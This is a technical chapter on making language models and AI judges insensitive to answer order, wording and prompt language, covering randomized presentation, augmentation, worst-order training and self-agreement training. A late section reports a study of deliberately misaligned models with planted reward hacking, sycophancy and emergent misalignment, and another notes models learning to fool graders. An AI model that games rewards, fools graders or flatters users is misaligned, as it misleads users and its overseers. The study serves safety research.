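Changing token positions or attention masks can't make a model ignore framing or language, because the versions contain different tokens. "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" are one example, and a question in English and its German translation are another. The network would have to map both versions to the same internal representation, which requires recognizing that they mean the same thing. A model can learn to do this fairly well, but its architecture can't guarantee it, especially when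 people disagree about whether two versions are equivalent. Units are easier because arithmetic can show whether two quantities are equal, and using dimensionless ratios as inputs can make a model's output independent of the units chosen.

A developer could guarantee that a model treats a few fixed words about a person's identity the same way, for example by giving "she" and "he" the same internal representation. But the model then couldn't tell those words apart when a request depends on the difference, and other clues to the person's identity would remain.

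## Randomized presentation in training and in evaluation

A developer who can't change a model's internals can still choose which form of an input the model receives. *Randomized presentation* means drawing that form at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two answers comes first. Developers use it in three settings:

- In training, they draw a new form each time the model sees an example, so that it learns from many forms. This is a kind of *data augmentation*, which means training a model on altered copies of its examples.
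- In a test, they draw one form for each question, so that no competitor always has the better position.
- In a real decision, such as the choice between two suppliers, they draw one form for that decision.

A test score averages over hundreds of draws, while a real decision depends on only one.

### Random order in a test

Suppose a tester compares two chatbots, A and B, on $N$ questions. A judge sees the two answers to each question in a random order, and the score is the share of questions that A wins. Let $s_i(g)$ be 1 if the judge picks A's answer to question $i$ in order $g$ and 0 if it picks B's, and let $\bar{s}_i$ be the average over both orders. Then

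$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(g_i)\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{s}_i$$

where $g_i$ is the order drawn for question $i$. The right-hand side is the score A would get if the tester ran every question in both orders. The random score is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of the average over forms, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, and it takes half as many runs.

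But the average over forms may have little to do with quality. If the judge always picks the first answer, the coin flip that sets the order determines every verdict, and A would win about 500 of 1,000 questions, give or take 16. The tester would conclude that the chatbots are equally good even if A's answer was better every time.

A milder bias makes differences look smaller than they are. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 40% of questions and the better answer on the rest. If A's answer is better on 70% of each group, A's expected score is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 62%. A still comes out ahead, but its lead over B shrinks from 40 points to 24.

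A tester who records the order can detect this without extra runs. In the milder example, A wins 82% of the questions on which it comes first and 42% of the others. The 40-point difference is the share of questions that position decides. But the difference measures only the net effect. If the judge favored the first answer on 20% of questions and the second on another 20%, the difference would be zero even though 40% of the verdicts depended on the order.

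Survey researchers used this design long before language models. In a *split-ballot* survey, they divide the respondents at random and give each group a different version of a question, for example with the options in a different order. Respondents usually see only one version, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. The disease problem had the same structure, with one group reading about lives saved and another about deaths. A split ballot shows that the wording changed some answers, but not whose. A language model keeps no memory between separate runs, so a tester can give it both versions and see which answers change.

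### Fairness before and after the draw

A random order is *fair before the draw* if every competitor has the same chance of each position. It is *fair after the draw* if the positions drawn didn't help or hurt any competitor. Tossing a coin guarantees fairness before the draw but not after it.

Candidates tend to get more votes when they are listed first on the ballot. California sets the order of names by drawing the letters of the alphabet at random, which gives every candidate the same chance of the top position but doesn't remove the advantage of having it. *Alphabet Soup*, by Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, studied more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021 and found that candidates of every group it examined gained from being listed first.

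Other places rotate the names, so the order differs between precincts. New York City did this in its 1998 Democratic primary, and *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, by Koppell and Steen, used the results to measure the effect of being listed first. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates got a larger share of the vote where they were listed first than where they were in any other position. In seven of those 71, this advantage was larger than the winner's margin, so listing one candidate first in every precinct could have decided the result. Rotation divided the top position among the candidates, which makes the total roughly fair after the draw as well, even though each voter saw only one order.

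The effect also depends on how much voters know. The Center for Civic Design (2025) cites an analysis of Ohio elections in which being listed first helped more when the race had little publicity or the candidates were not well known. Similarly, an AI judge's verdict is more likely to depend on order when the judge has only a weak preference.

*Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* studies elections in which voters rank the candidates on a grid, and finds that some voters appear to fill in the grid in a geometric pattern. Randomizing the order of the names prevents these votes from favoring any particular candidate, but the votes still carry no information about the candidates. Likewise, the choices of the judge that always picks the first answer carry no information about the answers, even when their order is randomized.

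Randomizing the order of options does not remove the effect of order from a single decision. If an AI system chooses between bids from Acme and Zenith once, in random order, each company has an equal chance of getting the favored position, but the loser may have lost only because of the order drawn. If the two companies compete for 500 contracts, with a new order drawn each time, their advantages will nearly even out. They won't even out for 500 job applicants who each get one decision, because one applicant's good luck doesn't compensate another for bad luck.

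The remedy is again to run the judge in both orders and, if the verdicts differ, have a person decide. When the verdict depends on the order, an openly announced lottery would also be better than a single run, because nobody would mistake its result for an assessment of the bids.

### Random forms in training

Chen, Dobriban and Lee describe how data augmentation usually works. At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples and draws a random form for each. It then calculates the *gradient*, which indicates how changing each of the model's weights would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. On average over the draws, these adjustments are the ones that would reduce

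$$\bar{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_g\,\ell\big(f_\theta(g \cdot x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one form, $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ is its right answer. One draw per example is therefore enough to train on the average over all forms. If the right answer is a letter or a position, it has to move with the option.

Random order removes any link between position and correctness in the training data. If the better answer came first in 70% of a judge's training examples, the judge could learn to favor the first position. After shuffling, a judge that always picked the first answer would be right only half the time. Using one order as the reference can turn the model's existing position bias into a consistent preference. Training on randomized order avoids this because the right answers come from outside the model.

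But the loss never compares the model's answers to two forms of the same input. It discourages the model from depending on order only because a model that changes its answer between forms must be wrong on some of them. For squared error, the decomposition used earlier for averaging shows that the augmented loss equals the squared error of the model's average answer plus the variance of its answers over the forms. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing either term, even if the other rises by a smaller amount.

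A model can also have a low average loss despite doing very badly on one form of a question. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 99% in 23 of the 24 possible orders of four options, and 10% in the remaining order. Its average logarithmic loss is 0.106. A model that gives the right option a probability of 90% in every order has a loss of 0.105. Training on average loss therefore favors the second model only slightly, although only the second is invariant.

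The loss also covers only the training inputs. Nothing in it requires the model to ignore order on inputs of a different kind.

### When random forms produce invariance

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes cases in which augmentation produces exact invariance, approximate invariance or hardly any.

Lyle proves that the result is exact for a linear model trained with squared error, if the changes of form also act linearly on the input, as reordering a list of numbers does. Suppose a model predicts a total from two quantities as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and both orders are equally common in the training data. Weights of 3 and 1 then have the same loss as weights of 1 and 3. Squared error is convex, so their average, weights of 2 and 2, has a lower loss as long as the quantities sometimes differ. The best weights are therefore equal, so the trained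 model ignores order on every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data.

This argument fails for neural networks, because averaging a network's weights isn't the same as averaging its outputs. Lyle trained one network on images of handwritten digits and another on images of clothing, with both sets rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. On new images of the same kind, each network's output varied only slightly with rotation. The digit network's output varied much more when it was given clothing images, and Lyle and colleagues report that this variation grew as training made the network more stable on digits. The clothing network's stability carried over better to digits, which Lyle suggests may be because the clothing images are more varied.

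Lyle also tested whether networks learn the rotations of a picture as one thing or as several. If a network's architecture makes it ignore rotation, all rotations of a picture produce the same gradient, so learning from one changes the network's answer to the others in the same way. For a network trained on randomly rotated photographs, the gradients for four rotations of one photograph differed about as much as the gradients for unrelated photographs. The network had learned to give similar answers to the four rotations without learning that they were equivalent.

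These experiments used small image networks, so they don't show how far the problem extends to language models. But they give developers a reason to test invariance on the kind of input the model will receive in use. A judge that has learned to ignore order when comparing news summaries may still have a position bias when comparing computer programs.

Augmentation doesn't need every form to improve predictions. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, study classical statistical estimators that combine a fixed set of $r$ basic functions. If the invariant combinations have only $r_{\text{inv}}$ dimensions, then a random set of forms gives the full statistical benefit once its size reaches about

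$$\frac{r}{r_{\text{inv}}}$$

up to a constant factor. For a weighted sum of ten numbers, $r$ is 10, and $r_{\text{inv}}$ is 1 because an invariant sum must weight every number equally. About ten random orders therefore do as well as all 3,628,800. Using the same set of forms for many tasks requires only slightly more.

Exact invariance is harder to achieve. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that it requires every form of the input if the functions can represent every kind of dependence on form. A weighted sum can't, so the ten rotations of a list of ten numbers are enough to make it invariant to order. A function that can also represent the effect of one item preceding another needs more orderings, because averaging over rotations doesn't remove precedence cycles.

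### Training on the hardest orders

Training on random orders reduces only the average loss, so a developer who cares about the worst order can train on that order instead. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts that contain several solved examples followed by a new case, where the order of the examples shouldn't affect the answer. For the open model Llama 3 8B, the worst order cut the score to half its average or less on more than 50% of the prompts in one task and more than 80% in another.

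Their method, PEARL, looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss on the hardest order:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \ell\big(f_\theta(g \cdot x),\, y\big)$$

Trying every order at each step would take too long, so a second, smaller network learns to find difficult orders. It estimates how much harder the task would become if two solved examples were swapped, converts these estimates into probabilities for whole orders, and samples one. The two networks are trained in turn, with the small one learning to increase the language model's loss and the language model learning to reduce it. The developer discards the small network after training, so running the language model takes no more computation than before.

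The table compares three ways of training Llama 3 8B on the same 13 tasks. The scores are for four other tasks and measure how closely the replies match a reference, with 100 for a perfect match. "Worst" is the score when every prompt has its least favorable order.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst | Random orders, average | Random orders, worst | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst |
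|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four solved examples, shuffling raised the worst score by 1.2 points but lowered the average by 2.0. It may have helped so little because solved examples already come in an arbitrary order in ordinary training, so shuffling them adds little variety. PEARL raised the worst score by 9.0 points and the average by 3.4. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that the average improved because the model learns the easy orders quickly and then learns more from difficult orders than from random ones.

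PEARL still leaves the model far from invariant. With four solved examples, the gap between the average and the worst score was 23.5 points after PEARL and 29.1 after ordinary training. The test was also small, with 100 prompts for each of the four tasks.

Whether the worst order matters depends on who chooses the order. If a developer's software shuffles the list just before each run, nobody else can pick an unfavorable order, and the average across orders describes what users can expect. If users or competitors control the order, one of them may find the worst order and exploit it.

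### Combining gradients from different wordings

Developers can't list every possible wording of an instruction, so they have to write a limited set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) studied how to train on such a set. The study trained models on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of the same instruction, and tested them on 11 others whose tasks weren't in the training data.

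Of the ways to spread the wordings over the training steps, drawing examples and wordings completely at random gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. Putting every wording of an example into the same step generally did worst among the schedules with several wordings. But random shuffling didn't reliably reduce the variation between wordings, which fits the earlier point that augmentation rewards good answers on average.

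Sadrieh suggests that different wordings of one example interfere when a training step combines them. For 57% of the weights in the smaller Llama model, the gradients from at least two of the five wordings had opposite signs, so averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. But the gradients as a whole pointed in broadly similar directions, and with random signs they would have conflicted on 94% of the weights.

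To reduce this interference, Sadrieh adapted a method for merging separately trained models. For each wording, the method discards the smallest 20% of the changes. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total and averages only those. If three wordings produce changes of 3, 2 and −1 to a weight, the ordinary average is 1.33, while the merged change is 2.5 because the method ignores the −1. A variant discards changes at random instead of by size.

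Both versions roughly halved the variation between wordings on the two small models, which have about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. This measure covers only examples a model solves with at least one wording, so failing consistently doesn't improve the result. The larger of the two models lost some accuracy.

The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and suspects that changes to such weights don't combine well one by one. Because the larger models differed in both size and training technique, it's unclear which was responsible. Merging also takes more memory because it requires storing a separate gradient for each wording. For now, random shuffling is the better default, and merging is an option for small models when consistent answers matter more than accuracy.

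Sadrieh also measured whether some wordings are worse overall. Two wordings, like two orders, can have the same accuracy but succeed on different questions, so Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst wording for each example with the gap for a whole dataset. On average, 54% of the gap for individual examples didn't appear in the dataset's totals. Choosing the wording with the best overall accuracy therefore leaves much of the sensitivity to wording in place.

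### One draw or several

For comparing two systems on a large test, one random draw per question is usually enough. A tester who can afford $2N$ runs of a judge has to choose between $N$ questions in both orders and $2N$ questions in one random order each. Suppose the systems are about equally good and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. If the flip rate is $f$, the variance of a system's score is

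$$\frac{1-f}{4N} \text{ with both orders,} \qquad \frac{1}{8N} \text{ with one order each}$$

In the first design, every flipped pair counts as half a win, so only the other pairs add to the variance. The second design is more precise whenever the flip rate is below 50%, as it was for most of the judges Zarei and colleagues studied. That comparison assumes the tester can get extra questions without added effort or expense. With a fixed set of questions, running both orders is always at least as precise as running one.

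Several forms of the same item are necessary when the individual answer matters, as it does for a job applicant or a patient. They are also necessary for measuring a flip rate or worst-form accuracy.

A developer can sometimes skip the second run, in which the judge sees the two answers in swapped order. Under BayesJudge's equations, if a judge biased toward the first position picks the second answer, it would pick the same answer after a swap, because the bias would then favor that answer. The developer therefore needs to check only the verdicts that agree with the bias. This shortcut requires a judge whose bias always has the same direction and whose verdicts vary little by chance, so the developer should first confirm both on pairs run in both orders.

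## Training a model to agree with itself

In self-agreement training, the developer gives the model two forms of the same input and penalizes any difference between its answers. The developer can do this even when nobody knows the right answer. Training on random forms requires right answers, and its loss never compares the model's answers to two forms of the same input.

### The objective and its trivial solution

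Africa and Mani give a general objective for consistency training. In the notation used here, it is to minimize

$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,g_1,g_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(g_1 \cdot x),\, f_\theta(g_2 \cdot x)\big)\right]$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are changes of form drawn at random and $d$ is the distance between two answers. If $f_\theta$ is the probability a judge gives to P, then $d$ can be the squared difference. For the judge that gives P 95% in one order and 30% in the other, this is 0.42. For written replies, another model can decide whether the two mean the same thing. Pres and colleagues consider this practical because checking whether two replies agree is much easier than writing consistent ones.

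A useless model can have a perfect score on this objective. A judge that always gives P a probability of 50% has a loss of zero, and so does a chatbot that answers every question with "It depends." Pres and colleagues warn that training could settle on overly cautious replies of this kind. They therefore recommend combining the penalty with a second term:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda D(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the agreement penalty, and $L$ can be either of two terms. The first is an ordinary task loss on examples with known answers. A model that gives every input the same answer gets most of these examples wrong, so the task loss penalizes collapse. The developer needs correct answers for only some of the inputs, because the agreement penalty can be computed without them.

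The other option, which requires no right answers, is to penalize the model for drifting from the original. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose training forces the judge in the example to give P the same probability in both orders. If that probability is 50%, the average KL divergence of the new judge from the original is 0.46. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the probability is 74%.

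This 74% is the geometric mean of the judge's probabilities in the two orders, and the drift penalty always leads to that mean when the agreement penalty is strong enough. So in the ideal case, the model learns to give in one run the answer a developer would otherwise get by averaging over every form. Like averaging, this training keeps any bias that all the forms share.

### What the forms should agree on

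The agreement penalty requires the answers to match, but it doesn't determine what the shared answer should be. Suppose a developer asks a model in three wordings whether a contract allows early termination. The model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for the first two wordings and 10% for the third. The table shows four possible training targets.

| Target | Aim for all three wordings | Resulting answer |
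|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Yes", by two votes to one | Yes |
| Mean | 43% "yes" | No |
| Most confident wording | 10% "yes", as in the third wording | No |
| Wording with the most trustworthy feedback | The success rate that this wording reaches | Depends on the feedback |

A penalty on the squared difference leads to the mean, because it pulls the answer for each form toward the others with equal strength. With the mean, a confident answer to one wording can outweigh hesitant answers to two others, while a vote ignores confidence. Which is better depends on whether the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

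A vote across the two orders doesn't help train a judge that compares two answers, because it ties whenever the judge changes its choice with the order. The judgment from the more confident order can be a useful target. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in BayesJudge's equations, the judge is more confident in the order where its position bias favors the answer it really prefers. That order therefore always picks the answer the judge prefers overall, but it exaggerates the preference, giving 95% instead of 74% in the example. This argument doesn't apply to different wordings, since a wording can make a model confident for a bad reason.

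The fourth target comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They point out that developers often have reliable feedback on some forms only. Software can grade a multiple-choice version of a question, but an open-ended version needs a grader model, which the trained model may learn to fool. A symmetric penalty is risky here. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the expected losses on two forms, the gradient of the squared gap between them is

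$$2(R_1 - R_2)(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_2)$$

Training can therefore close the gap by improving results on the worse form or by worsening results on the better one. Wang and colleagues prevent the latter by treating the result on the reliable form as a constant in the penalty. The penalty then changes only the model's results on the other forms, while the model keeps learning on the reliable form from that form's own feedback.

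They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, using both checkable and open-ended versions of each task. The table gives worst-form accuracy, in percent, on test prompts built differently from the training prompts.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| Rewards and symmetric penalty | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
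| Rewards and one-sided penalty | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

The symmetric penalty did harm in safety and moral reasoning, where feedback on the open-ended versions was least reliable, but not in mathematics, where software could check most answers. This fits the explanation, although some of the safety prompts were jailbreaks, which do have a corresponding clean prompt.

The one-sided penalty can also make the model worse on a wording it already handles well. Suppose only the first wording in the contract example has reliable feedback, and the right answer is "no". The model starts out succeeding 40% of the time on that wording and 90% on the third. The penalty then pushes the success rate on the third wording down toward 40% until the first has improved. Wang and colleagues intend this, because a model that scores higher on an open-ended form than on the checkable one may be fooling the grader,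 but in this example the higher score is genuine.

### Majority votes as training labels

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) combines three of these targets. The model answers several wordings of the same question. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the label, and the model trains to give it for every wording. A second loss averages the model's probabilities over the wordings where it gives the majority answer most confidently, and pulls its probabilities for the other wordings toward this average. The method skips questions with no majority answer.

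They tested it on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings per question. The tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. Swarm distillation is an earlier method that pulls the model's predictions for all wordings toward their mean.

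| | Original model | Swarm distillation | Majority label only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| Agreement (%) | 66.9 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Standard deviation of F1 across wordings | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the majority label. The second loss added about half a point of F1 and nothing to agreement, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. On these datasets, the majority label was clearly a better target than the mean. A second small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved by similar amounts with the full method, gaining 8.0 points of F1 and 14.2 points of agreement.

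The gains also transferred to wordings not used in training. On four datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on 5 or 10 wordings and tested on 5 others. F1 and agreement on the unseen wordings generally rose with the number of training wordings, though one dataset dipped slightly at 10. They also trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the others. F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64, each by about 7.5 points on average.

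On three datasets, the original model did badly and its majority answers were often wrong. Training raised agreement on these datasets, but F1 either barely changed or fell. In one of them, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training raised agreement on that task from 85% to 87%, while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Hejabi and colleagues also checked for collapse by examining the model's activations just before it answers. After training, different wordings of the same question produced more similar activations on 10 of the 11 datasets. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the activations for questions with different right answers were at least as far apart as before, so the model had not simply learned to treat all questions alike.

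The model produced all the training labels, but the researchers used right answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. This offers some protection against collapse that a developer with no right answers wouldn't have. Like averaging, the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

### Reinforcement learning versions

A developer who has the right answers can reward correctness and stability together. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on reordered copies doesn't reliably achieve both. They fine-tuned two small models on eight orders of every example, and the table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on one order. SearchQA contains questions about a set of documents, and GSM8K contains school math problems. Consistency is the share of eight random orders for which the model gives its most common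 answer.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, eight orders | Consistency, one order | Consistency, eight orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SearchQA | 58.8 | 56.3 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SearchQA | 59.7 | 58.7 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 22.8 | 14.4 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 15.2 | 12.2 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

Consistency rose in all four cases and accuracy fell in all four. Chu and colleagues propose a reinforcement learning method instead, called Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. DGAO presents each question in several orders and gives each reply a reward $R$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates the reply's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

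$$A = \alpha\,(\bar{R}_{\text{question}} - \bar{R}_{\text{batch}}) + (1-\alpha)(R - \bar{R}_{\text{question}})$$

The bars stand for averages over all orders of the question and over all questions in the training step. The first part is higher for questions the model gets right in most orders, and the second is higher for right replies than for wrong ones to the same question. The first part is at its lowest when the model gets a question wrong in every order, so the model isn't rewarded for consistent errors.

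Chu and colleagues report that DGAO improved both accuracy and order stability on document questions, mathematics and classification. There is some reason in the formula to doubt that the stability term caused these gains. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the question's average cancels out, and the advantage is half the difference between the reply's reward and the batch average. A larger $\alpha$ gives a reply credit for the success of other replies to the same question. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.8, the model answers a question correctly in 75% of orders and the batch average is 50%, even a wrong reply has a positive advantage of 0.05. Over many samples this credit averages out, because the model answers each order separately and its reply to one can't affect the others. DGAO may therefore work mainly by rewarding correct answers across many different orders.

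Advice often has no right answer to reward. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on questions about jobs and investments. The questions came in pairs that differed only in whether the person asking was male or female. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DGAO also builds on and which scores each reply relative to the average of its group. Their reward has two parts, both based on *entropy*, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. One part rewards high entropy, which they treat as a sign of an informative reply, and the other rewards a small gap in entropy between the replies to men and women. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages generic answers.

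After training, the gap in average entropy fell from 0.06 to zero for job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investment questions. This is weak evidence of consistent advice. Neither original gap was statistically significant at the 5% level. More importantly, entropy depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so scrambling a reply's letters would not change its score. The model could recommend nursing to women and engineering to men without penalty if the two replies had the same entropy. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss some of what users mean by consistency, and suggest comparing the meaning of the replies in future work.

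### Agreement on a fault

The main objection to self-agreement training is that a model can agree with itself on a fault, as Africa and Mani's experiment with planted faults showed for sycophancy. They applied their seven methods to 108 deliberately misaligned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of fault:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. The training examples included programs written only to pass the known tests.
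- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that follows from narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy* came from about 20 math problems in which the user proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The model then went on to confirm wrong answers too.
- A *spurious correlation* came from restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a good rating.

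Only two of the seven methods, BCT and ACT, need a clean prompt. In the other five, the model writes its own training labels. One method keeps the most confident of three replies, and another uses a separate model to choose among replies generated in different ways. In a third, the model answers in three formats, and the answer is kept only if at least two agree. In the last two, the model revises its own draft or grades its own reply. Only the three-format method compares answers to different forms of a question, so the study is indirect evidence about training for agreement across orders or wordings.

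The table shows how often the rate of a fault fell and the average change in that rate, in percentage points. The last column is a control in which the model trained on its most probable reply to each prompt, with no selection or revision.

| Planted fault | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change, five label methods | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT | Average change, control |
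|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Like reward hacking, emergent misalignment mostly became less frequent, though results varied widely between runs. The large reductions from ACT and BCT should be treated with some caution because models trained with these methods scored only 28% and 26% on the MMLU exam, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the other five methods. Some of the drop in reward hacking may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

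ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues but increased it here. Africa and Mani explain that the models with planted sycophancy were often sycophantic on the clean prompt too, and training then copied that behavior to the other prompts.

### When selection makes a fault worse

For methods that write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, Africa and Mani prove a condition for making a fault worse. Let

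$$\eta(s) = P(\text{reply is faulty} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ rises with the score, keeping the best-scoring reply increases the share of faulty labels, and choosing among more replies increases it further. If $\eta$ falls as the score rises, selection reduces that share, and if $\eta$ is constant, selection has no effect on it.

For example, suppose half of a model's replies get a high score and half a low one, and 60% of the high-scoring replies are faulty, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single reply is faulty 50% of the time. The higher-scoring of two replies has a high score 75% of the time, so it is faulty with probability $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4$, or 55%. With four replies, this rises to 59%.

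In the experiments, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 points in most cases, so selection should have made little difference, but reward hacking still changed a good deal. When Africa and Mani varied the number of replies for three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using a single reply reduced reward hacking by 15 to 22 points, which was the best or nearly the best result for each method. The control in the table also reduced it without any selection. Africa and Mani conclude that much of the effect comes from training a model on its own output, which shifts its general style of reply, and that the rule for choosing among replies matters less.

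Sycophancy seems to be an exception. The control left it almost unchanged on average, while four of the five label methods increased it by 4 to 8 points. This suggests that selecting or revising replies contributes to this increase. But only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison. Most of the methods also sampled replies more randomly than the control did, which may explain part of the difference.

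Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking. A sycophantic model confirms the user's answer in much the same way every time, so training it to agree with itself reinforces the sycophancy. Reward hacking takes a different form on each task, so the same training tends to reduce it. As evidence, they report that the labels from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, comparing responses to different forms of one prompt would test stability more directly than comparing two models.

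If the explanation is right, it also applies to position bias. A model that prefers the first answer changes its choice when the answers are reordered, so training it to agree with itself should weaken that preference. The same training would leave a preference for longer answers in place or strengthen it, because reordering doesn't change which answer is longer.

The pattern also depends on the model. In the ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking never fell, and it rose by 23 points on average. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. Because a result from one model may not hold for another, developers should repeat safety tests after self-agreement training, even if the model passed them before.

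## The language of the prompt

Self-agreement training suits features that should never affect the answer, so it is harder to apply to language. A question in Swahili should usually get the same answer as its English translation, but the right answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" may depend on the language, because people who ask it in different languages probably live in different countries.

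The language of the prompt affects some models much more than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to eight models in the country's four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 93.8% for Claude and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral answered "yes" to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers. The questions isolate the effect of language fairly well because every version concerns the same country. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

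### Why translation is only roughly reversible

Translation can lose information, such as the difference between German "du" and "Sie", or add it. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. "Knesset" would have turned a question that could apply to any country into one about Israel, and translating that question back into English would not have restored the original.

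A model's probabilities also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is" and 13% after the German translation. They attribute such gaps to differences in vocabulary and in how the model splits text into tokens. Requiring equal probabilities in every language would therefore be too strict.

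### English answers as the target

The simplest remedy is to treat English as the standard form. A developer can translate every prompt into English before the model answers, or train the model to give its English answer in every other language. This often helps because models are usually trained on far more English than any other language. But if the model is wrong in English and right in Japanese, training it to match its English answer replaces the right answer with the wrong one.

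How often that would happen depends on the model and the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. The table gives accuracy on two of its four question types. Questions of the first type have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics. Questions of the second type are about local knowledge that is mostly recorded in the local language, such as traditional instruments or regional food.

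| Model | Same everywhere, original language | Same everywhere, English | Local knowledge, original language | Local knowledge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Most open models did better in English, but the strongest commercial models did worse in it, especially on local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues also looked at questions about a particular region that a model got right in only English or only the original language. Each of the four commercial models in the study got 61% to 73% of these questions right in the original language. Training those models to copy their English answers would therefore spoil more answers than it corrected.

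Some of this gap may come from translation errors, since nobody checked the translations in full. Gemini lost 5.6 points in English even on questions that have nothing to do with place. But it lost 11.9 points on local knowledge, so translation errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

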